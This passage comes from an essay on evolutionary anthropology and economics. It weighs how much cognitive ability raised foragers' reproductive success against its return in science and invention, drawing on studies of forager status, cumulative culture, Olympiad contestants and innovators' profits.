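*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) is the largest synthesis of this evidence, combining 288 statistical results from 46 studies. Its measures of status were physical formidability, hunting ability, material wealth and political influence. Its measures of reproductive success included fertility, number of mates, wives' age or productivity, children's deaths and surviving children.

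The overall correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31). Among foragers alone it was 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32), which means status accounts for about 3% of the variation in men's reproductive success. Hunting ability, strength, wealth and influence all had about the same effect.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested the idea that status mattered less among foragers, who tend to be egalitarian and have little property to accumulate or pass on. They cite, among others, a 2009 study led by Monique Borgerhoff Mulder of how wealth passes from parents to children in small-scale societies. The correlation between status and reproductive success was about the same among foragers as among farmers (0.18) and small-scale gardeners (0.17). It was 0.29 among herders, but this was based on only 15 results and the difference was not significant. In other primates,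 the correlation between male dominance rank and mating success was about 0.66 (0.80 on a transformed scale).

The correlation between men's status and their number of surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, was 0.30 in societies that allow men several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. Status correlated more strongly with fertility and mating success than with children's survival, so in polygynous societies much of the return to status probably came from outcompeting other men.

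Studies of single societies suggest which abilities matter. In *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, von Rueden and Gurven studied the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, and distinguished dominant men, who would probably win a fight, from prestigious men, who had wide influence in their community. Both had more children within marriage than other men their age, but only prestigious men also had fewer of their children die. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, prestige came from leadership, oratory, traditional skills such as hunting, and newer skills for dealing with markets and towns. These skills probably depend more on learning and reasoning than winning a fight does.

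*Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, men with several wives had more living children than other men their age, and men who were more popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives. Popularity may reflect social intelligence, but it may equally reflect kindness, a large family or good looks.

### From skill to cognitive capacity

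None of von Rueden and Jaeggi's four kinds of status directly measures reasoning, memory or ecological knowledge. The hunting studies likewise classify men by their catch, their role or their neighbours' opinions of them. Studies that measured foragers' knowledge or reasoning and then counted their surviving children would give much more direct evidence. Koster and colleagues note that most hunting datasets record hunters' ages but not their strength, knowledge or motivation. Strength and ecological knowledge both level off at about the age when hunting skill peaks, so age cannot separate their effects.

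Strength is an obvious confounder, since strong men may both hunt well and attract wives. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* found that masculine traits taken together predicted men's mating success but not their reproduction, though it had far less data on reproduction. Childhood health is another possible confounder, since a boy who was well fed and seldom ill may grow up both more intelligent and more fertile, even if his intelligence does not increase his fertility.

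Luck has the opposite effect and hides real differences between hunters. If one hunter makes a kill on 30% of days and another on 20%, it would take about 150 days of records for each man before the gap reached two standard errors. Koster and colleagues had about 98 records per hunter for the Ache, but only about 21 per hunter for the Matsigenka of Peru. If luck accounts for half the variation in measured hunting success, a true correlation of 0.25 between hunting skill and number of children will appear as about 0.18.

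Living foragers are also an imperfect guide to ancestral ones. None of the societies in Koster and colleagues' dataset lives entirely by hunting or foraging. Kaplan and colleagues note that modern foragers' birth and death rates always imply a growing population, which cannot have been normal over two million years. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that status may have mattered more in the past if modern foragers are unusually egalitarian because they live in poor habitats.

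### A range for the fitness return

For men, the fitness return to one standard deviation of extra cognitive capacity is roughly the product of three quantities:

(correlation of capacity with status) × (correlation of status with number of children) × (standard deviation of family size ÷ average family size)

The last term turns a correlation into a percentage change in family size. If men average two surviving children and family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, this term is 0.71. Its real value is probably higher, because some men never marry and a few have several wives. The middle term comes from von Rueden and Jaeggi's result for foragers. The first term is a guess, because none of these studies measured it.

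| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity with status (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Status with number of children | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Relative spread of family size (assumed) | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Extra surviving children | 0.4% | 4.6% | 16% |

On these assumptions, a man with more cognitive capacity than about 84% of other men would have between almost no extra children and 16% more, with a middle estimate of about 5%. This is a net return, because the number of children already reflects any loss from the extra energy his brain uses.

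Selection on genes that both sexes carry depends on the average of the returns to men and women. The women's return could be as large as the men's, since skill matters in their work too. Hiwi women bring in about four times as much root food at 40 as at 20. If the women's return were zero, the average would fall to between 0.2% and 8%, with a middle value of 2.3%. The estimate also omits any effect of a child's own ability on surviving to adulthood, and about 40% of forager children die before age 15.

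Even a 2.3% return is hard to reconcile with how slowly the brain grew. If half of the variation in capacity is genetic, a return of that size would raise average capacity by one standard deviation in about 90 generations, or 2,200 years. Brain volume tripled over two million years. If its standard deviation is about 10% of the average, that growth amounts to roughly eleven standard deviations, or one every 180,000 years. This is more than eighty times slower, a gap that needs an explanation even though brain volume is only a rough proxy for capacity.

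The true return may have been much smaller, if good health or other advantages not passed on through genes explain much of the link between status and children. Or the return may have been real but failed to accumulate over generations. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that mutation and the reshuffling of genes between generations may break up the combinations that made particular men successful. Selection would then remove harmful mutations in every generation without raising the average much. The return may also have varied with the setting and been near zero for long periods.

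All these estimates compare people within a community, so they leave out benefits that everyone shared, such as better survival for all the children who ate a skilled hunter's meat. Comparing camps with different numbers of skilled hunters could reveal such a benefit, but only if the camps had similar game, water and disease.

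## Why brains that evolved for foraging can do science

Extra ability brought a forager more children only if it helped with the problems of a foraging life, such as tracking game, finding honey and keeping allies. Foragers did not need calculus, but people whose ancestors all foraged until about ten thousand years ago can learn it, and two people invented it in the seventeenth century. Any argument that infers the technological payoff of intelligence from its reproductive payoff depends on how that was possible.

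### Wallace's puzzle

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised the problem at the end of an 1869 article and developed it the next year in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. He began with a principle he shared with Darwin, that selection can make an organ only as good as its owner needs in the struggle for existence.

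He then compared skulls, counting the average ape brain as 10. On that scale, he put the brains of the peoples he called "savages" at 26 and those of "civilised" people at 32. The few prehistoric skulls then known were about as large as modern ones. Yet he thought foragers needed little more intellect than wolves that hunt in packs or foxes that bury spare food, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough. Their actual brains seemed to him "prepared in advance" for civilisation. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders guide the development of cattle.

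Before reading Wallace's article, Darwin wrote to him on 27 March 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child", meaning natural selection. On 14 April, after reading it, he told Wallace that he differed "grievously" from him about humans and saw no need for an additional cause, though he admired the rest of the article. "I groan over Man", Darwin wrote the following year. He set out his own account in *The Descent of Man* in 1871. Wallace replied that he accepted every argument for human descent from a lower form, but doubted that known laws accounted for every step.

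Some of Wallace's evidence was poor. According to SciPer's *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, one reviewer objected that inferring intellect from brain size contradicted physiology, since elephants and whales have larger brains than people. Wallace's low opinion of foragers came from a ranking of races that was common in Victorian Britain. But he correctly inferred that, with the right upbringing, a forager's brain could do far more than foraging required.

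The puzzle remains even if no intelligence guided human evolution. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* describes human intelligence as going far beyond the needs of a savannah habitat and proposes mate choice as the explanation. If that is right, part of the fitness return on intelligence came from impressing partners, so this return is an even worse measure of the practical usefulness of intelligence than hunting returns are.

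### Reasoning in a foraging life

Wallace's claim that foragers had little use for their intellect does not fit what anthropologists later saw. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker cites Napoleon Chagnon's account of Yanomamö hunters in Amazonia. They recognised an occupied armadillo burrow by a kind of insect that gathers nowhere else, filled it with smoke from a slow-burning termite nest, and found the other exits by watching where smoke came out. When they had dug several holes and missed the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened for the knot. He then laid the vine along the ground above the burrow to show where to dig, and they hit the armadillo on the first try.

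Pinker argues that this kind of reasoning gave people a way of life that he calls, after the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore, the cognitive niche. Plants evolve poisons, and animals evolve armour and speed. Other species need many generations to evolve a way past each defence, but people can invent a trap or a way to detoxify a root within one lifetime and share it by talking. Their prey can adapt only through genetic change, which is slower. Because the plants and animals in each new habitat have different defences, selection favoured a general ability to work out causes over a fixed set of tricks.

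Louis Liebenberg, who learned from trackers in the Kalahari, argued in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that some tracking takes the same reasoning as physics. A tracker can simply follow clear footprints, but on hard or stony ground the prints run out. The tracker then has to imagine what the animal was doing, guess where it went, and look there for signs that would confirm or refute the guess. In Liebenberg's view, physicists also explain visible signs by things they can't see and test the explanation by its predictions. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Melvin Konner had found something similar in the 1970s when they discussed animal behaviour with !Kung hunters, who distinguished what they had seen from what they had inferred or heard, and readily admitted ignorance.

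Tracking resembles one part of science, forming and testing hypotheses, more than it resembles the whole. A tracker gets an answer within hours, about animals he has watched since childhood, and rarely needs numbers, whereas a physicist may wait years for a result about objects nobody has seen, and depends on instruments and mathematics. If tracking had contained everything science requires, we would also have to explain why science took hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Liebenberg's case is good evidence that foragers could form and test hypotheses, but much weaker evidence that foraging skill predicts scientific skill.

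The American philosopher Chauncey Wright gave another answer to Wallace in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870). He suggested that even the simplest use of language may demand more brain power than the greatest skill in anything else. If so, a forager who can talk already has most of the brain power a philosopher needs, and the two should have brains of similar size. Darwin cited the point with approval.

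### Putting old abilities to new uses

To explain how reasoning about armadillos could become reasoning about inflation or electrons, Pinker argues that people treat abstract subjects as if they were physical ones. For example, English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that a light went from green to red, and that a meeting went from three to four. They also speak of forcing a door open and forcing a person to leave.

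Inferences about place also hold for possession. If a thing moves from X to Y, it is now at Y and was not before, and if Michael gives something to Lisa, she now owns it and did not before. Reasoning about force similarly carries over to other causes. Without the push, the door would have stayed shut, and without the threat, the person would have stayed. Scientists mostly reason about the values of variables and what changes them, so Pinker thinks that a mind with concepts of place and force, a memory that notices analogies, and a grammar for combining ideas has the basic equipment for science.

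Some evidence suggests that these links are more than figures of speech. Children make errors they cannot have copied, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which treats time as space. In experiments, simple spatial reasoning interferes with people's thoughts about time and possession. This shows that the concepts share some machinery, but not that the sharing makes science possible. Pinker supports that step mainly with evidence about how students learn, for example by picturing a chemical substance as tiny objects joined by connectors.

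Pinker also admits that applying a forager's abilities to science is hard work and requires schooling. Most people in most times have counted "one, two, many" and estimated larger numbers, and untutored people's ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's.

His account also predicts that geneticists will find signs of selection on genes that affect language and intelligence. He cited *FOXP2*, a gene that impairs speech when damaged. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018) later found no evidence of recent selection on the gene in a larger and more varied sample of people. The human version could still have spread much earlier, since Neanderthals had it too, but it now seems weaker evidence for his account than it did in 2010.

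The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought Wallace had made a different mistake. In *Natural Selection and the Human Brain* (1980) he compared the brain to a computer that a factory buys to issue pay cheques. The same machine can analyse election returns, because the reason for installing it does not limit what it can do. Two years later he and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word exaptation for a trait that now serves a use it was not selected for. Feathers are the standard example, since they probably kept animals warm before any animal flew. Gould also counted features that were never selected for any use but arose as by-products of something else.

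Reading is an exaptation, meaning that it uses brain abilities that evolved for other purposes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until the last few centuries most people could not read, so natural selection is very unlikely to have produced an ability specifically for reading. Yet readers of very different scripts use nearly the same small area of the visual cortex. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* explains such abilities mainly by teaching. It argues that people build environments rich in organised information, and that a few small changes to an ape-like mind were enough for children to learn from them.

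Pinker sees no need to give exaptation a primary role in human mental evolution, although he explains science as the reuse of evolved abilities. He and Gould differ over where the reusable abilities came from. Pinker argues that selection built a general talent for causal reasoning because it helped people get food, while Gould argues that much of what the brain can do was a side effect of its size and complexity. If Pinker is right, a larger fitness return would at least be a sign of a more useful ability, whereas Gould's view allows an ability to have a very large technological return without ever having had any fitness return.

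### The same brain with different tools

Humans made stone tools for most of the last 300,000 years and built a nuclear reactor in 1942, with much the same brains. If the brain stayed the same, comparing the two periods separates its effect from the effects of everything around it.

The average human brain is smaller today than it was in ice-age *Homo sapiens*. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018) found in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* that skulls reached the present range of brain shapes only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The comparison with living people is therefore safest for the last 35,000 years, and people still foraged for about the first 25,000 of those years.

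Common ancestry is a second reason to think that foragers already had the capacity for science. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), people left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago and had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago. Descendants of those first Australians now work as doctors and astronomers, as do people from every other branch of the species. The capacity is much more likely to have been present in their common ancestors than to have evolved separately in every branch.

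Genetic change has been too slow to explain the progress from muskets to nuclear reactors. Modern science began about 400 years, or 16 generations, ago. Over 16 generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers of a variant with a 3% reproductive advantage would grow by a factor of 1.03¹⁶, or about 1.6, so a variant that 10% of people carried would reach about 15%. Many variants together could shift average ability, but only a little.

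If foragers could have done science, something else kept them from it for a very long time. Evolving Thoughts' *cultural evolution and population density* describes a paper in *Science* which argues that people were effectively modern by 200,000 to 160,000 years ago, and that elaborate culture appeared tens of thousands of years later because populations became denser. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's *The cultural evolution of technology* adds that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than things made by animals with very limited minds. Termite mounds have ventilation that no termite understands, but selection took millions of years to refine it, and human tools have improved far faster.

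### What explorers could not work out alone

Boyd and colleagues compared individual intelligence with stored knowledge by looking at how clever people fared without that knowledge. Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed in 1845 with three years' food and the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration. Ice trapped his ships at King William Island, and everyone in the party eventually died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps with lead poisoning from the tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". In 1903–1904 the Norwegian Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived the stay.

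The Inuit had to learn many skills. Women sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. Hunters waited over seals' breathing holes, using a bit of down to signal a seal's arrival. Families heated snow houses to between 10 and 20 °C with lamps that burned seal fat. The Inuit also made strong, short bows from driftwood by lashing woven sinew along the back.

Party size complicates the comparison between Franklin and Amundsen. Franklin took more than a hundred men and Amundsen had six companions, and an island that feeds small bands of skilled hunters may not feed a hundred newcomers, whatever they know. Sickness and starvation would also have made it harder for Franklin's men to invent ways to survive. Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* describes a journey in which party size is less of a problem. In 1860 Robert Burke set out across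 Australia from a camp at Cooper's Creek with three companions, six pack animals and twelve weeks of food. The party reached the northern coast after eight weeks, but the food ran short on the way back, and Burke and two of the others died. Towards the end they lived partly on nardoo, a fern that local people ate safely, but they probably failed to remove a substance in it that destroys vitamin B1. The survivor, John King, lived with the Yandruwandha people until a rescue party found him.

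The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they were healthy, experienced Arctic foragers. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years afterwards the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and none of the best kind of fishing spear. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char in their streams. They remembered these tools but could not make them. When a group from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 with the lost skills, the Polar Inuit adopted the skills at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

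A single inventor can also make things worse. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and that people make safe by long leaching and toasting. Cyanide does serious harm over years even in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong, so in this case an individual does best to follow the recipe.

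These cases show that a human brain alone is not enough for living in the Arctic or the outback. They do not settle how much reasoning went into the recipes over the centuries.

### Toddlers and apes

If people rely so heavily on stored knowledge, the most important human ability may be the one that gives them access to it. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests covered the physical world, including finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and judging which tool would work. Others covered the social world, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following a gesture and reading a person's intentions.

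Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tests right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tests children scored about 74%, roughly twice as high as either ape. The children already had brains more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but they were no better than chimpanzees overall at reasoning about objects. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills that develop early and let children absorb a culture, and that the wider advantage comes later from what they learn.

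Critics pointed out that the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The apes' upbringing also differed greatly from the children's. A later result casts doubt on the physical tests too. In 2012 Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the whole set of tests to baboons and macaques, which did about as well as the apes on most of them, despite having much smaller brains. If the tests barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, they might also miss a real difference between chimpanzees and children.

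Experiments on copying support the same conclusion and depend less on scores. Boyd and colleagues describe studies in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some necessary actions and some plainly useless ones. Children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless steps. Chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but the children's habit would preserve a recipe for bitter manioc, in which necessary steps can look useless.

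### Improvement without understanding

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested how much reasoning people need to improve a technology, in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Each participant had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a track by sliding weights along its four spokes. The next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels got faster over chains of five people, but people late in a chain were no better than people early on at judging which of two wheels would roll faster.

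In a second version of the experiment, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels again improved without an improvement in participants' understanding. Inheriting a theory also narrowed people's search, because the wheel's speed depends both on how close the weights are to the centre and on where its centre of mass starts, and people who received a theory about one of these tended to neglect the other.

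François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) replied in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They partly replicated Derex's experiment, in which the wheels improved but understanding did not, and found that understanding rose along with speed. They argue that people make use of a predecessor's tool by reasoning about how it works, so social learning supplies material for technical reasoning but cannot replace it. Derex's participants lacked a correct theory of the wheel, but they could still compare speeds, keep a good arrangement and change one thing at a time. Nobody has shown that a mind without those abilities could improve the wheel.

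Boyd and colleagues list practices outside the laboratory that work although the people who use them cannot explain why. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy and while nursing, which lowers their risk of poisoning, but they give other reasons for avoiding them. Long before anyone knew of microbes, cooks in the Americas put chillies in meat dishes, which probably protected people from infected food.

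The history of the kayak keel shows both reasoning and accident at work. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters could not fire them from a kayak because it veered off course as soon as they stopped paddling. From 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European rudders. It was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger men who copied him made such crude plates that they hid them under the water out of embarrassment, and found that a hidden plate kept the kayak steady. Other hunters refined it over the next fifty years. Reimer had worked out the problem and borrowed a solution, but the important improvement was an accident whose value somebody recognised.

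### Why copying alone brings no benefit

Pinker argues that knowledge is more valuable once people can share it, because one person's discovery benefits many people. Boyd and colleagues think this argument skips a step, which can be seen in a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988).

Suppose that the right technique for a place adds *B* to fitness and that working it out alone costs *L*. Some people work it out, and a share *m* of the population instead copies a random member of the previous generation at no cost. In each generation there is a chance *u* that conditions change and every old technique stops working. Let *q* be the average chance that a copier ends up with a working technique. A copier succeeds if conditions have not changed and the person copied had it right, either by learning or by copying, so

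*q* = (1 − *u*) × [(1 − *m*) + *mq*]

Learners gain *B* − *L*, the benefit of the right behavior minus the loss from learning it. Copiers gain *Bq*, where *q* is the chance that the behavior they copy still works. Suppose *B* is 10%, *L* is 2%, and the chance *u* that a behavior goes out of date before it is copied is 5%. A lone copier among learners then succeeds 95% of the time and gains 9.5%, while learners gain 8%, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy other copiers, more of what they copy is out of date, and *q* falls. Copying stops spreading when 79% of people copy, because *q* is then 0.8 and copiers also gain 8%.

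The whole population then gains 8%, so average fitness is the same as before anyone copied, even though selection favoured copying at every step. By contrast, when everybody copies an invention, the group as a whole does better. In Rogers's model the copiers add no information, and the supply of fresh information shrinks until they lose their advantage.

Boyd and colleagues describe three ways social learning can do better, all of which help a population produce or select good techniques. People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not. They can start from what the last generation achieved and improve it slightly. Or they can compare several teachers and copy the most successful.

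A small change to the example shows the first way. Suppose everyone copies a technique, tests it without reducing their gain, and works out a new one only if the copied one fails. Everyone then ends up with a working technique, so copying fails only in the 5% of generations when conditions change. The average gain is 10% − 0.05 × 2%, or 9.9%. It rises from 8% because people can tell whether a technique works, which takes individual intelligence.

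The second way works because small improvements are easier than large ones. About half of all small random changes to a working bow design help, while a large random change almost never does. A person who inherits a good bow can therefore improve it by tinkering, and the next generation starts from the improved bow, whereas someone who learns alone has to start from nothing.

The third way needs the least understanding. A hunter can gain by copying every feature of his uncle's better bow, including its thickness and taper, even if only the sinew plaiting matters. But the rule for choosing whom to copy matters a great deal. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if people only copied whatever was most common, even a much better arrowhead would never spread.

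### Why cumulative culture is rare

Many animals learn from one another, but only humans clearly build up techniques that no individual could invent. In *Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) argue that a mind able to copy complicated techniques accurately uses a lot of resources and is useful only if there are such techniques to copy. Those techniques exist only where many people can already pass them on. The first individual with the ability would therefore use the extra resources but find nothing to copy that it could not have learned alone.

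Selection can remove a rare ability that would benefit everyone if it were common. Suppose an ability lowers its carrier's fitness by 1% but also raises it by 20% multiplied by the share of the population that has the ability. When everyone has it, each person's fitness is 19% higher. When one person in a thousand has it, the benefit is 0.02%, so carriers lose 0.98% and selection removes the ability. It spreads only once more than 5% of people have it, because at 5% the benefit equals the loss.

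Some other process must get a species past that point. Chance could do it in a small, isolated band. Boyd and Richerson suggested that the ability to learn by observation may first have evolved for something else, such as guessing what other people intend, which helps an individual even when nobody else can do it. In that case, the ability behind cumulative culture was an exaptation, and the social skills in which Herrmann's toddlers excelled may be a trace of that origin. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a gradual route, in which people came to depend more on each other's knowledge as they moved into foraging, and this strengthened selection for passing that knowledge on.

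The example also shows that a fitness return can be a very poor guide to how useful an ability is. The return is about −1% when the ability is rare in a population and +19% when it is universal, though the brains that have it are the same in both cases. The fact that other apes did not evolve this ability is therefore weak evidence that it would have been of little use to them.

### Numbers of minds

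How many people share a culture also affects how much it can hold. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that over about 8,000 years of isolation the people of Tasmania lost a series of useful skills, which probably included bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs. His explanation assumes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, and a few do better by luck or insight. If a typical copy falls short by *α* and copies vary by an amount *β*, average skill changes in each generation by

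*β* × (0.577 + ln *N*) − *α*

where *N* is the number of learners. In a larger population the best copy is likely to be better, and the next generation learns from it. For a skill with *α* = 7*β*, improvements outweigh losses once the population exceeds about 600. For a harder skill with *α* = 9*β*, the threshold is about 4,500. A population of 4,000 would steadily improve the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, though none of its members had become less able.

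The evidence from real populations on whether larger groups have more complex technology is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in Oceania and found more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, where populations were larger. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people mostly learn from their parents and a few others, not from the most skilled person in the society. They also find little archaeological support for a link between population and complexity. People may also have dropped tools that local conditions had made less useful. That explanation fits the Polar Inuit's loss of kayaks less well, because they started using kayaks again as soon as someone showed them how.

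### Mind, knowledge and numbers together

Stored knowledge does little for a mind that cannot take it in. Experiments that raised chimpanzees in human homes show this by keeping the culture and changing the brain, the reverse of the constant-brain comparison. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes took in another, Viki, who could say about four words after years of teaching. Both animals had attentive teachers, but neither came close to learning what a child learns in a human home.

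Output, then, depends on capacity *c*, on the stock of knowledge *K* and on the number of people *N*. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

output = *c* × *K* × *N*

Suppose each member of a band of 30 people can use one unit of knowledge, and each member of a scientific community of 30,000 can use 1,000 units. With capacity *c* = 1, the band produces 30 and the community 30 million. A 10% rise in capacity adds 3 to the band's output and 3 million to the community's. The proportional return is the same, but the absolute return is a million times larger for the community. The 30 million can't be divided into shares due to capacity, people and knowledge, because the three are multiplied and output would be zero if any of them were zero.

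The assumption that knowledge and ability multiply each other's effects may be wrong. Knowledge can stand in for ability, as when a person with no gift for chemistry makes manioc safe by following the steps. Where that happens, more knowledge makes extra ability less valuable. In other work, more knowledge makes ability more valuable because there is more to apply it to. Hardly anyone could have used the idea of a neutron chain reaction before the discovery of the neutron, but afterwards a few able physicists used it to build a reactor. Foragers' family sizes cannot show which pattern is more common in science.

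The factors also reinforce one another. A better technique feeds more people, who make more attempts at improvement and retain harder skills. Average family size soon falls back to its earlier level, but the population, *N*, stays larger and raises the output of every later generation.

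## Technological returns: what extra ability yields in science and engineering

The formula output = *c* × *K* × *N* is a guess about how ability (*c*), knowledge (*K*) and numbers (*N*) combine. Studies of mathematicians, inventors and AI laboratories give some evidence of what ability contributes.

The meat of one deer feeds one camp once, but anyone can copy a discovery, and later work can start from it. When somebody solves a mathematical problem, nobody has to solve it again. Copying removes an inventor's lead in relative fitness but multiplies the technological return. A technique that saves each user one hour a year saves 30 hours a year in a band of 30 people and eight billion hours among eight billion people, though the inventor did the same thinking in both cases.

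Copying also means that only the first solution counts. Suppose a hundred teams each have a 1% chance of solving a problem this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Doubling each team's chance would raise this only to 87%, because several teams would often find the same answer. On a harder problem, where each team has a 0.01% chance, doubling raises the overall chance from about 1% to about 2%. Extra ability therefore adds most on problems that nobody else is about to solve.

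### Olympiad contestants and inventors

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives teenagers six problems worth up to seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced 4,711 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their later publications and citations in mathematics. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, ten extra points are associated with about 29% more publications and 55% more citations.

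These contestants were all among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so extra ability still brought returns near the top of the human range. Gold medallists were also about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from top-ten mathematics programmes.

An exam sat at 17 is a noisy measure, which makes the relationship with ability look weaker than it is. Training and enthusiasm make it look stronger, since a teenager who loves mathematics will practise more for the Olympiad and be more likely to make a career of it. Citations don't measure how much later a theorem would have appeared without its author.

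Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% less than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Based on the percentages above, these gaps are as large as those between contestants whose scores differ by 16 to 19 points, which is a very large difference.

Engineering shows a similar link with ability. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, matched Finnish patent records to income data and IQ scores. People with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and IQ mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. The result held among brothers close in age, so family background cannot explain all of it.

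### Does the return flatten?

Psychologists have long debated whether ability stops mattering above some threshold. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris, 2021) compared test scores with later education, work, health and social life in four long-running British and American surveys with 48,558 participants. It found no level beyond which higher scores stopped helping, and they almost never did harm. General surveys include very few leading scientists, though, so this is evidence about ordinary careers.

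Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) seem to contradict this in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. They linked the military test scores of 59,387 Swedish men to their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

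The two results are compatible because Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able the highest earners are, while Brown and colleagues asked how much better people of higher ability do. Suppose 20 men in a group of 1,000 are exceptionally able, and each has a 5% chance of reaching a top-paid job, against 1% for everyone else. Exceptional ability then makes success five times as likely. Yet on average only 1 of the roughly 11 men in top jobs is exceptional, because there are 980 other men in the group. Swedish conscription scores also usually use a nine-point scale. The top score covers about the best 4% of men, so it cannot distinguish a very good engineer from a brilliant one.

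### What innovators keep

Wages are a poor measure of what someone's ideas are worth to others. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. He reasoned that higher productivity would raise profits to the extent that innovators kept the gains, and would otherwise lower prices. He concluded that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001.

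Nordhaus estimated that innovating firms keep about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations create for society. At that rate, an engineer whose improvement is worth $100 million to society would bring her firm about $2.2 million, and her own raise would be a fraction of that. Output could therefore rise steeply with ability while wages barely moved. Nordhaus inferred his figure from profits and productivity across the whole economy, so it is an average, and the share may differ greatly between industries.

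An innovator who wins a close race can also earn more than her extra ability adds to society. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million a day for 20 years, or $7.3 billion, and the winner keeps 2.2%, about $161 million. If a rival would have produced the same invention 30 days later, the winner's extra ability added only $30 million. Nordhaus's 2.2% is a share of the total return to an invention, which can be far larger than the marginal return to one person's ability.

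### Abler people and family size today

Fitness and scientific output can move in opposite directions. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) used a genetic score that adds up many variants linked to staying longer in education. Among 109,120 Icelanders, people with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the effect was stronger in women. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990. Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component may be falling two to three times as fast, because their score captures only part of it.

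In *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (2019), Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay linked cognitive test scores from conscription to family size for all Swedish men born in those years, and found that men with higher scores had more children. Compared with brothers of average ability, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children and men in the highest group had 0.09 more.

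The Icelandic decline is weaker evidence about cognitive capacity itself than the Swedish result. It was based on a genetic score for education, which also reflects traits such as patience and liking school, and long study may delay women's childbearing more than men's. The Swedish result, however, leaves out women. Even in Sweden, most of the gain came from being above the bottom of the range. A man in the top group had about 0.09 more children than an average man, or 4–5% of a two-child family. By contrast, a few extra Olympiad points at the very top of the range went with a visible rise in research output.

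### Harder ideas

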